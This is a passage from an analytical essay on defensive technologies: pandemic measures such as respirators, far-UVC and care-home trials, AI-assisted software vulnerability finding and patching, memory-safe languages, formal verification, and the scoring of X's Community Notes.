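Esvelt describes a warning system for individuals, in which phone software records which phones have been close to each other without revealing whose they are. If someone three or four contacts away tests positive, the user gets a warning and can start wearing a mask or stay at home. The software would remain inactive until a pandemic began, and Esvelt thinks it could help even if only a small share of people joined. An app called NOVID did much of this during Covid with a central server, and a decentralised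 version is also possible. This kind of warning suits d/acc because people choose for themselves how to respond.

### Respirators for the people who keep things running

Esvelt distinguishes active defences, which people have to use, from passive ones, which protect them while they go about their lives. Respirators are the most important active defence. A reusable respirator has a soft, rubber-like facepiece and replaceable filters, and usually costs tens of dollars. A powered respirator costs more, but its battery-powered fan pushes filtered air to the wearer, so it can be more comfortable and depends less on a perfect seal.

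Esvelt roughly estimates that someone who shares a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to as many as 10,000 infectious doses. A powered respirator in perfect condition would reduce that to between one and six. That might still be enough to infect the wearer, so he suggests adding germicidal light inside the device. He also wants respirators that people can drink through, take off safely and wear all day without hiding their faces. In 2022, nobody had yet developed affordable equipment that met his standard, although he thought it needed no scientific breakthrough.

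Society could keep going if the people who supply food, water, power, policing and healthcare had such equipment. Esvelt estimates that they make up about 10% of the American population, or roughly 33 million people. If reusable respirators cost $50 each, buying one for each of these workers would cost about $1.7 billion, not counting storage and spare filters. Anyone can buy a respirator, but Esvelt thinks governments may be the only buyers able to stockpile enough for a whole population.

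### How clean air works

People soon tire of wearing masks, and some won't wear them at all, so passive defences such as ventilation, filters and germicidal lights are appealing. Engineers measure these defences in air changes per hour. One air change means that a roomful of clean air has come in. Filters and germicidal lights don't bring in outdoor air, so engineers rate them by the number of air changes that would remove as much live virus.

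If a sick person keeps breathing out virus into a well-mixed room, the amount in the air settles at a level that depends on how fast the room gets rid of it. Ignoring the virus that dies or settles by itself, the effect of adding a cleaner is:

Share of virus left = V / (V + E)

V is the existing number of air changes an hour, and E is the number that the cleaner adds. If a room has three air changes an hour and the cleaner adds six, a third of the virus is left. To get down to a tenth, the cleaner would have to add 27.

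Far-ultraviolet light, or far-UVC, can produce very large values of E. Ordinary germicidal ultraviolet light destroys the genetic material of viruses and bacteria, but it can also burn skin and eyes, so installers have to enclose it or aim it above people's heads. Far-UVC has a shorter wavelength, usually 222 nanometres, which proteins absorb strongly, so it hardly gets through the outer layer of dead skin or the film of tears on the eye. Microbes are small enough that it can still penetrate and kill them. People can therefore stay in a room while the lamps are on.

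*Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of five lamps in a 32-cubic-metre chamber with three air changes an hour. The researchers released bacteria continuously and counted how many were still alive in the air. With the lamps bright but within an American exposure limit for skin, live bacteria fell by 98.4%, which they calculated was equivalent to about 184 extra air changes an hour. At exposures near a much stricter international guideline, the fall was 92%, equivalent to about 35 extra air changes an hour. They calculated that a portable air cleaner would have added between six and 16.

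They chose a bacterium that is harder to kill with far-UVC than flu viruses or common coronaviruses, so the lamps might work better against those viruses. But the chamber had good air mixing, and they warned that reductions in real rooms could be significantly smaller. Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues (2024), in *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus*, tested a mouse virus in a room where people were working and again found a large reduction. Whether the lamps keep indoor air safe to breathe is less settled. Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter*, studied how the light produces ozone and fine particles in a small conference room. Ozone irritates the lungs, which is a good reason to keep some ventilation when installing the lamps.

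The lamps have become much cheaper. In 2022, Esvelt put the cost at $10,000 to $20,000 a year for 100 square metres. Kaufman prices one newer lamp at $500 in *Contra Binder on far UVC and filtration*, a reply to Damon Binder's argument that filters were the better buy. He calculated that in a 30-square-metre room, the lamp and the cheapest filter both cost $53 over five years for each air change an hour. But filters at full speed are so noisy that people unplug them, and running the filter at half speed doubles its cost to $106. In a room eight times as large, his figures were $230 for the lamp and $848 for the filter at half speed.

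Kaufman's figures for the lamp come from modelling software, whose estimates for the small room ranged from 0.4 to 44 air changes an hour across 25 pathogens. Filters remove all of them at much the same rate, along with dust and smoke. One reader replied that even the cheaper lamp would cost more than nine months' pay at Nigeria's minimum wage, and Kaufman suggested using a filter there instead. A school or a dance hall in a rich country can clean its own air without help from the state, but many people elsewhere can't afford to.

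### What happened in care homes

Killing microbes in the air is useful only if fewer people get ill. Care homes are a good place to test this, because residents spend most of their time indoors and are very vulnerable to infection.

In *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (2025), Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues tested ordinary germicidal ultraviolet appliances in four Australian care homes for 110 weeks. They divided each home into two matched zones and ran the appliances in one zone for six weeks while those in the other stayed off. After a two-week gap, the zones swapped. There were 227 respiratory infections with the appliances on and 248 with them off. The estimated infection rate was 9% lower with the appliances on, but the plausible range ran from 23% lower to 9% higher, so the main result was not statistically significant.

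Because the trial had run for much longer than planned, the researchers also analysed the running total of infections. It grew by 2.61 a week without the appliances and 2.29 with them, a statistically significant difference of 12.2%. But they chose this analysis after the trial had begun to depart from its design. A running total also includes all earlier infections, which can make a small difference look steadier than it is. A modest benefit is fairly likely, but the trial didn't establish one.

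Filters did no better in a larger trial in England. In *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*, Hay, Brierley and colleagues (2026) randomly chose which of 91 homes would get portable filters in communal rooms and some bedrooms. Among the 1,158 residents in the main analysis, those in homes with filters averaged 0.99 respiratory infections per winter, compared with 1.04 in homes without. After adjustment, the results were compatible with anything from a 36% fall in infections to a 33% rise. Fifteen filters would cost a home about £10,275 over five years, including electricity and replacement parts. Hay and colleagues advised homes not to rely on them.

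Several air scientists objected that the filters were too weak to test the idea properly. In CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*, Joseph Allen of Harvard and Linsey Marr of Virginia Tech separately calculated that the filters provided only one or two air changes an hour, while the CDC recommends five. Staff mostly kept them on the lowest setting because of the noise. If a room already had three air changes an hour and the filters added 1.5, the formula suggests that two-thirds of the airborne virus would remain.

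Allen also doubted that the filters were on for long enough. Hay and colleagues counted a resident as compliant if the filter was on at as few as 20% of checks, although they also reported that the typical filter was in use on 97% of days. Most filters therefore probably didn't stand idle, but a filter used on a given day could still be off for much of it. The critics are probably right that stronger filters would have cleaned the air better. Hay replies that the trial measured what happens in ordinary care homes, where a resident may switch off the filter to save electricity. If residents often do this, it weakens the case for filters as a defence that is supposed to work without anyone's cooperation.

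In *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026) followed 635 residents of 12 homes in Denmark for six months. One home had far-UVC lamps in its common rooms, another had them in common rooms and bedrooms, and ten had none. After adjustment for age, the rate of infections needing hospital treatment was 88% lower in the home with lamps only in common rooms. It was 31% lower in the home with more lamps, a result compatible with no effect.

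If the lamps caused the 88% fall, it is odd that more lamps had less effect. The study did not assign homes at random, and each lamp group had only one home, so any other difference between the homes could explain the result. For example, the home with the best result cleaned its common rooms every day, while the other home with lamps cleaned them weekly. The count also included urinary infections, and cleaner air would probably not prevent many of those. The researchers' listed affiliations include the company that made the lamps. Kristensen and colleagues call the results preliminary and want a randomised trial.

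A lamp that kills 98% of the microbes in a chamber may not clearly reduce illness among residents, who also catch infections in bedrooms without lamps, from staff who lean over them, and by touch. If lamps removed 90% of the virus in a lounge, but only 20% of infections happened there through the air, total infections would fall by about 18%. The Australian trial and Hay and colleagues' trial were both designed to detect a 50% fall. Neither could reliably detect an 18% fall, which might still be well worth having in a pandemic.

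Distance from an infected person also matters. CIDRAP's *Hotel experiment suggests air mixing can help curb flu transmission* describes an experiment in which volunteers stayed in a hotel with people who had flu, and none of the volunteers caught it. The researchers suggested that rapid air mixing had broken up the plumes of breath near each sick person, though the volunteers may also have had some immunity and the sick people may have coughed too little. In a room without much mixing, someone sitting opposite a person who is coughing may inhale the virus before the air is cleaned near the ceiling.

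Better evidence is coming. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* (Nix, Meeker and colleagues, 2024) describes a planned randomised trial of far-UVC in Canadian care homes, and *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* (Cornille, Luneau and colleagues, 2026) describes a French trial of germicidal ultraviolet light. The non-profit Blueprint Biosecurity is spending about $1 million on two teams that will test far-UVC against virus that people have breathed out, according to UNMC's *Josh Santarpia, PhD, announced as EXHALE award recipient* (2025). In *Cost-benefit analysis of far-UVC lamps for reducing indoor infection transmission*, Matysik, Christian and colleagues (2026) already rate the lamps as highly cost-effective for Switzerland and Germany, but they used a model and say the result needs testing in real buildings.

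### When several partial defences are enough

A protection that would disappoint a care home manager can still help to stop an epidemic. As in Buterin's imagined pandemic, what matters is whether the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, falls below 1. Suppose that a disease has a reproduction number of 3, that air cleaning cuts transmission by 40%, and that masks cut what remains by 50%:

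3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9

The outbreak shrinks, although neither measure could have stopped it alone. But suppose that air cleaning reaches only 80% of transmission, because the rest happens in homes and buses without it. Air cleaning then cuts the total by 32% instead of 40%:

3 × 0.68 × 0.5 = 1.02

Now the outbreak grows. Starting from 1,000 new infections in one round, the tenth round after that would have about 350 in the first scenario and 1,220 in the second. With these numbers, the outbreak shrinks only if air cleaning reaches the places where more than 83% of transmission happens, so the people who control the last few badly ventilated buildings can decide for everyone whether it does.

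The 40% is an assumption, and the care home trials do not firmly support it. If air cleaning cut transmission by only 9%, the size of the uncertain fall in Australia, the reproduction number with masks would be about 1.37. Masks would have to cut transmission by about 63% to bring it below 1. The calculation also assumes that the two measures work independently. This is only roughly true, because both act on virus in the air and neither does much about touch.

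More contagious diseases are even harder to contain. *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks* includes an estimate that widespread ventilation, filters and germicidal light would cut the spread of a measles-like disease by 68%. If each case would otherwise infect 15 people, it would still infect nearly five.

### Vaccines and the time they take

A vaccine can protect people wherever they are, but developers must first identify the pathogen. Newer methods shorten the work that follows. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions for a harmless piece of a virus. The body's cells make that piece, and the immune system learns to recognise it. To target a new disease, manufacturers can change the instructions and keep most of the production process.

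The first Covid vaccine of this kind won national approval about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Governments and charities have since set a goal of 100 days. Esvelt thinks even 100 days could be much too slow. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he pointed out that the Omicron variant infected half of Europe and a quarter of the United States within 100 days of its first sequencing. An attacker who released a virus in several airports would give it a head start.

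Vaccines are also the protection that small communities are least able to make for themselves. A dose can be cheap (the US government's first order from Pfizer cost $19.50 a dose), but someone has to pay for trials, factories and regulators before the first dose exists, so everyone depends on a few decisions. In August 2025, the US health department announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, and the towns and clinics that might have needed those vaccines had no say.

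Air cleaning and masks can make a slow vaccine more useful, even when they fail to stop an outbreak. Suppose each round of infection takes five days, the first round has 1,000 new cases, and a vaccine arrives 100 days later. At a reproduction number of 3, the virus would have run out of people to infect long before then. At 1.37, there would be about half a million new cases per round by the time the vaccine arrived. At 1.02, there would be about 1,500, and most people would still be uninfected when vaccination began.

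## Making software and networks harder to attack

As with a vaccine, somebody has to identify the threat before making a software patch, but producing more copies doesn't take a factory. Once a programmer repairs a flaw in a widely used program, a billion people can have the repair at almost no extra cost. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, defenders eventually win if they can find nearly all the flaws. By 2026, AI was finding tens of thousands of flaws, and repairing them and getting the repairs onto people's machines was the slow part.

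### One flaw against many

An attacker needs only one way in. Suppose a hospital uses 50 programs, and each has a 2% chance this year of containing a flaw that an attacker finds and uses. The chance that attackers exploit none of them is about 36% (0.98^50). If each program's risk fell to 0.2%, that chance would rise to about 90%.

The hospital can also arrange its network so that one flaw isn't enough to expose patient records. If an attacker has to get through three separate barriers, with a 20% chance at each, the attack succeeds less than 1% of the time. But if flaws are so common that the attacker has an 80% chance at each barrier, it succeeds about half the time. Extra barriers help much more when the software behind each one is fairly secure.

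Defenders can copy a repair with little effort, and they can search their code for flaws before releasing it, when no outsider has seen it. How much these advantages help depends on how quickly people can get from a suspected flaw to an installed patch.

### From finding a flaw to installing the patch

After someone finds a suspected flaw, someone has to check that it is real. The finder then reports it privately to the program's maintainers, the people who look after its code. They write a patch, test that it doesn't break anything else, and release it for users to install. By convention, finders wait 90 days before publishing the details. If the maintainers release a patch sooner, finders publish about 45 days after its release.

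The AI company Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Volunteers maintain many of these projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), includes figures for the most serious flaws at each step.

| Step | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
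| Confirmed as real and this serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Checking was slow because outside security firms had to reproduce each flaw. About 91% of the flaws they checked were real, though many were less serious than the model had estimated. Patching was slow because maintainers were already overloaded, partly with worthless AI-written reports from other people. Some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. The last number was low partly because many reports were only weeks old and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Still, finding flaws twice as fast does little for users if checking and patching don't speed up too.

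Releasing a patch can put people who don't install it in more danger, because attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. In March 2017, Microsoft patched a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had kept secret for its own use. The agency's tool for exploiting the flaw leaked, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to lock computers around the world, disrupting about a third of National Health Service trusts in England.

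Hospitals have good reasons to patch software slowly. They can't switch off a scanner whenever an update arrives, and some medical devices need the manufacturer's approval for any change. Other organisations are slow too. Moody's, the credit-rating company, found in October 2026 that organisations typically take three months to patch vulnerabilities that attackers exploit.

### Memory-safe languages

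Programmers can avoid this process for any flaw they prevent. Many of the worst flaws come from mistakes in handling memory. In C and C++, the older languages behind most operating systems, a program can write data into a space without checking that it fits. Data that doesn't fit spills into neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chooses it carefully may be able to take over the computer.

Memory-safe languages prevent most of these mistakes. Java manages memory automatically while a program runs, which sacrifices some speed and control. Rust gives programmers about as much control as C++, but its compiler, the tool that turns code into a working program, rejects code that might use memory after releasing it. A Rust program that tries to write past the end of a list normally stops instead.

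Google has used these languages for much of the new code in Android, its phone operating system. Memory mistakes made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% about five years later, according to the security company ThreatDown. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% in 2025. The number of memory flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the falling share doesn't just reflect an increase in other kinds of flaw.

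Android now contains about 5 million lines of Rust. Google has found one potential memory vulnerability in that code, and caught it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. One flaw is a tiny sample, and people have had much longer to find mistakes in the older code. But even if nine more turned up, the rate would be about 500 times lower than in C and C++.

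Programmers at Google do not seem to work more slowly in Rust, despite the usual objection that secure programming slows people down. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of programmers there, and found that they spent about 25% less time reviewing Rust changes than C++ ones and had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Teams may have picked easier jobs for Rust, which could explain some of the difference.

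Rust's protections still have gaps. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", which programmers use for tasks such as controlling hardware and where they take responsibility for some of the safety checks. In one near miss, a Rust program could write past the end of its allotted memory. Android's memory manager had placed empty guard areas around that memory, so an attack would only have crashed the program.

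Memory-safe languages also don't prevent mistakes in a program's logic, such as forgetting to check a password. By October 2026, attackers had exploited two of the flaws that Anthropic and its partners had found, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Neither was a memory mistake. One let attackers slip commands into a website's database, and the other let them forge a login session.

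### Proving that software is correct

Formal verification can rule out logic errors too. Programmers write a specification, an exact mathematical statement of what a program should do, and then prove that the code always does it. A small, well-tested program checks every step of the proof.

Testing a function that returns the larger of two 32-bit numbers on every possible pair would take nearly 600 years at a billion pairs a second, while a short proof covers them all. But the proof shows only that the function meets its specification, which may be incomplete. If the specification requires only that the answer be at least as large as both inputs, a function that always returns the largest possible number meets it. The programmer also has to require that the answer be one of the two inputs.

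Klein and colleagues, in *seL4* (2009), proved that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of C, matched its specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, and the work would have taken one person about 20 years. They assumed that the hardware, the compiler and some hand-written low-level code worked correctly. An attacker could still look for a way in through any of those, or through ordinary programs running on top.

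A security proof can be correct and still miss an attack, as happened with Wi-Fi. Researchers had proved security properties of the exchange in which a device and a router agree on a key. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could trick devices into reinstalling the same key, which made some of their traffic readable. The proof was still valid, but its model didn't cover when a device installs the key.

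AI could greatly reduce the work of verification by writing proofs, because the checker rejects a bad proof no matter who or what wrote it. Nobody has to trust the AI or read 200,000 lines of proof, but people still have to read the specification and decide whether it describes what they want. That is realistic for a small component with a clear job, such as an encryption library. It is much harder for a hospital's whole computer system, because staff may not agree on what it should do.

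### AI systems that find and repair flaws

Most existing software has no proof of correctness, and nobody will rewrite it all soon. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, ran a two-year contest to see whether AI could repair such code by itself. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source projects, and seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semi-final a year earlier.

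The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, at a cost of about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that the $152 covers one success, whether proving that a flaw exists, writing a patch or assessing a report. A finished repair can take several of these. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. That overstates the cost for a single system, because the teams often duplicated each other's work.

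All seven teams agreed to release their systems as open source, which fits the d/acc preference for tools that people can run themselves. But the systems need a language model, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for their models. The teams found 83 vulnerabilities in follow-up work that ended in March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Language models' scores on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). OpenAI launched a security tool called Aardvark in late 2025, and Amazon and Microsoft have their own internal agents, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic adds AI vulnerability scanning to Claude Code*. Google DeepMind's CodeMender, announced in October 2025, both finds flaws and writes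 patches. By then it had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects, each reviewed by a person.

The largest effort is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to give selected organisations early access to the Mythos Preview model. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. By July, Glasswing had uncovered at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, according to a survey of only some of the partners.

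Repairs to open-source code have been far slower. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) analyses Anthropic's public figures up to 2 November. Anthropic had 37,966 findings from its open-source scans and had listed 7,349 of them publicly. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports, the list contained 5,276 findings, of which 217 were marked as fixed. In the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. Maintainers had received another 4,866 reports not yet marked as fixed, which would take almost 50 years to work through at the pace of those eight weeks.

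The real record is probably better than that. Patrick Garrity, who did the analysis, had counted 442 published vulnerabilities that Anthropic could take credit for, about twice as many as Anthropic lists as fixed, so the list seems to miss many repairs. It also leaves out what partners repair in their own products. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it is hardly a neutral judge of an AI company that finds them. But Anthropic also says that checking and patching are the bottleneck, so the two companies mostly disagree about how valuable it was to find the vulnerabilities.

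Garrity points out that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities, and he takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. We can't tell from this count alone whether the flaws were never very useful to attackers or whether defenders repaired the useful ones in time, which was the aim of the project.

The quality of the reports may be getting worse as Anthropic tries to move faster. In October, it began offering maintainers reports that no person had checked. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes how Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer program used in a huge number of devices, assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity. One project can't establish a general error rate, especially one that has had unusually careful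 scrutiny for years. Even so, a volunteer who has to reject more than half of the reports is doing the checking that Anthropic's reviewers couldn't keep up with.

AI can also write the patches, but The Hacker News says these sometimes add new flaws, so somebody has to check them. Anthropic's security product requires a person to approve every patch. Automating more of the checking may be the best way to speed up repair. The systems in DARPA's contest, for example, could prove that a flaw was real by triggering it, then run the same attack on the patched program.

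### A new design and an old one

Defenders save the most work when they find a weakness before anyone uses the system. HAWK, a candidate for a new American standard for digital signatures, was designed to resist future quantum computers. Digital signatures let people check who sent a message and that nobody altered it. HAWK had survived two years of expert review when the AI model Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who was not a specialist in the field, found a better attack in about 60 hours. The work cost roughly $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

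The attack cut HAWK's effective key size in half. Breaking the smallest version would take about 67 million times less work than experts had thought, though the larger versions were still impractical to attack. Doubling the keys would restore the original security but remove much of what made HAWK attractive. Anthropic told the designers in June and published the attack in July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day (PostQuantum.com, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, 2026), and no hospital or volunteer had to install anything.

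RSA, an encryption method from the 1970s, is built into equipment all over the world. Each RSA key depends on a large number made by multiplying two primes, and anyone who can work out the primes can break the key. From 2020, the largest number anyone had publicly factored in a well-known series of challenges was 829 bits long. In September 2026, according to PostQuantum.com, researchers working with AI coding agents raised the record to 862 bits and, 16 days later, to 896. The agents had adapted existing software to run on graphics chips. Stephen Weis of Anthropic, who set the second record, said that many organisations with large collections of these chips could now break 1024-bit keys.

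Longer keys solve most of the problem, and they show how large a defensive advantage can be. By NIST's estimates of key strength, moving from 1024 to 2048 bits makes a conventional attack about four billion times harder, while the owner's computer does only about eight times as much work to sign a message. NIST stopped approving 1024-bit keys for new signatures at the end of 2013. Old equipment can stay vulnerable because its owners don't know which keys it uses or can't change them. A new key also can't protect messages encrypted with the old one that somebody has already recorded.

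### Who becomes safer

So far, the clearest gains have gone to organisations that write their own software and have staff to repair it. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a tool for its business customers, those customers used a publicly available model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic explains that these companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually go through volunteers.

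A hospital mostly runs other people's software, so it has to wait for its suppliers to send updates and then install them. Palo Alto Networks, a security company in Project Glasswing, put more than five times the usual number of patches into one release, and Microsoft expects to release more patches for some time. If a small hospital gets ten updates a month and one employee spends half a day testing each, the testing takes five days. Five times as many updates would take 25 days, which is more than a working month. If the hospital falls behind, attackers can use better AI to study a larger number of published patches and look for flaws the hospital hasn't fixed.

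Volunteer maintainers have a similar problem. Anthropic scans important open-source projects for free, but according to its *OSS Scanner* page, brand-new projects don't usually qualify and the service is for maintainers who can already keep up with reports of serious flaws. The projects in most trouble are therefore poor candidates. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a $35 million fund for open-source security that Anthropic announced in August. The fund provides Claude credits, which can pay for AI to write patches but not for maintainers' time. Anthropic had earlier donated $4 million directly to open-source security organisations.

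Small states benefit whenever someone fixes widely used software, but few outsiders have a reason to check a tax system that only one small country runs. When Anthropic chose new Glasswing partners, it looked for code where an attack could be catastrophic. For most of these partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, far more than Estonia's population of about 1.3 million. Governments could pay for scans of their own systems, but they would also need people to act on the results.

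In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the partners' discoveries had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, and announced a programme that would send engineers to organisations defending power grids, water systems and transport. Such help is probably more useful to a small water company than another list of flaws. For people with no security staff at all, the best protections are automatic updates and software with fewer flaws. Google's use of Rust benefits phone users who have never heard of it, but only if their phones still get updates.

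### Who counts as a defender

In April, Anthropic chose to give Mythos Preview first to a limited group rather than release it to everyone. The group included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, along with over 40 other organisations, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools, so nearly all of those Anthropic regarded as defenders went without its best tool, at least for a time.

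Anthropic's main reason was that the skills for finding and repairing a flaw also help people exploit it, and no company had safeguards strong enough to allow one use and block the other. It also expected rivals to have similar models within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards, so it wanted the most important software repaired first. In February 2026, OpenAI gave a similar reason for its own vetting scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, saying that a request to find flaws in code can look the same whether the person wants to fix them or exploit them. Whether such a head start is long enough depends on how fast repairs go compared with the spread of the models, and the open-source figures are not encouraging.

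Some critics doubt Anthropic's motives for limiting the release. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares it with OpenAI's decision in 2019 to publicise the dangers of its model GPT-2 while holding it back. The comparison is a fair warning about marketing, but Mozilla's 271 repairs are good evidence that this model could do what Anthropic said. An open release would have helped volunteers and small states sooner, but also attackers. I think some delay was reasonable, because attackers can use a flaw within hours while defenders often take months to install a patch.

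But a private company then decides who deserves protection first. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for which security professionals can apply. The Hacker News reports that when one of Anthropic's models was tested on 50 tasks, the safeguards blocked all of them without approval, 46 at the level for defensive work, and none at the level for authorised teams that test defences by attacking them. At that last level, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as with no safeguards. The same request can therefore succeed or fail depending on whether Anthropic has approved the customer making it, and a volunteer without an employer or a formal contract may find it harder than a bank to prove good intentions.

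Governments also influence who can use AI models. Anthropic works with the US government to expand access to its Mythos models. In 2026, the government also issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic was offering newer versions of both by October, but a foreign hospital or ministry that relied on such a model would have reason to worry about losing it during a dispute with the United States.

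Since August, Anthropic has let business customers use Mythos 5 to scan their own code and get back a list of flaws and suggested patches, but they can't give the model other instructions. This restriction makes misuse harder, so Anthropic can offer the scans to many more organisations without vetting each one so closely. These customers still depend on Anthropic for every new scan, whereas anyone can download one of the open-source systems from DARPA's contest, keep it, and run it with whichever language model they can get.

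## Protecting shared information and essential supplies

Anyone can download the code that decides which fact-checks appear on X (formerly Twitter), but only X can attach a fact-check to a post. Many tools for protecting information and supplies have a similar weakness. People can use them without asking permission, but a few people control the website, factory or satellite network behind them.

### Fact-checks that opposing camps accept

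Community Notes, X's fact-checking system, lets volunteers write short notes about posts they think are misleading and rate one another's notes. An early version selected a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful", so a large political camp could push through notes that only its own members liked. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, a paper by Twitter staff, described a replacement designed to find agreement among people who usually disagree. It predicts each rating with this formula:

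Predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

A rating of 1 means "helpful" and 0 means "not helpful". The global mean, μ, measures how generous raters are overall, i_u measures how generous this rater is, and i_n measures how helpful people in general find the note. The viewpoint factors, f_u for the rater and f_n for the note, are positions on a single scale. Their product raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs. Only i_n counts towards publication, and it has to reach 0.40. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the same formula and threshold.

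The software chooses the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on the first three terms as on the viewpoint factors. When raters like a note from their own camp, shared viewpoint therefore accounts for most of their approval in the fit, and i_n rises only a little.

Suppose μ is 0.4, every rater is equally generous (i_u = 0), and raters fall into two camps, with f_u at +1 and −1. With those values fixed, the formula gives these results for three notes with 100 ratings each.

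| Ratings | i_n | f_n | Does X show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 from each camp, all "helpful" | 0.52 | 0 | Yes |
| 90 "helpful" from one camp, 10 "not helpful" from the other | 0.09 | 0.49 | No |
| 100 "helpful", all from one camp | 0.10 | 0.49 | No |

The second and third notes would both have passed the old 84% rule. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that the software learns whichever viewpoints best account for how people vote, so nobody has to label the raters as left or right. X still uses only one scale, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), so it could miss a dispute that splits people along a different line.

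A true note scores as badly as a partisan smear if one camp rejects it. *Community Notes* (2025) cites early evidence that notes rated helpful tend to be accurate, at least in some fields, so the system probably hides good notes more often than it shows bad ones.

### How much the notes slow false posts

When Twitter randomly chose which users would see notes, those who saw them were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, studied 40,078 posts on X. They used a weighted mix of similar posts to estimate what would have happened to each post without its note. Reposts fell by 46.1% after a note appeared, but by only 11.6% over the whole life of the post, which suggests that roughly three-quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note appeared.

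The delay is long because someone has to write a note and then enough people from both camps have to rate it. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours before the first note was written and another 7.2 hours before it got a verdict. About 88% of notes never got enough votes for a verdict. Notes do worse in emergencies. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* looked at widely shared false claims about two American hurricanes in 2024 and found that only 10% of the sample got a visible note, after 46 hours on average.

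*Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that over 99% of the misleading posts that later got a Community Note had a fact-checking reply before anyone wrote the first note. AI could turn those replies into draft notes within minutes, but people would still take hours to rate them. If AI did the rating too, readers would lose their main reason to trust a note, which is that people they agree with have approved it.

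*Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* found no evidence that introducing the system reduced engagement with misleading posts, and suggested that the notes were too slow. This is compatible with Slaughter and colleagues' result, since notes can work well on the posts they reach but still arrive too late to make much difference overall. Notes also don't seem to reduce later misleading posts by the users they correct. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared users whose posts got a visible note with users whose posts had proposed notes that stayed hidden, using posts from October 2022 to June 2024.

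Outsiders can check how X scores Community Notes, because the company publishes the code and the ratings. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) used them to reproduce the scoring. But X decides who may join, where notes appear and when the code changes, and a rival that copied the code would still have no raters. Meta has built its own version on X's model, so it has the same kind of control over notes on its own sites. Buterin suggests building something like Community Notes into web browsers, so that it could cover the whole internet. That would make the notes independent of social network owners, though browser makers are also few and large.

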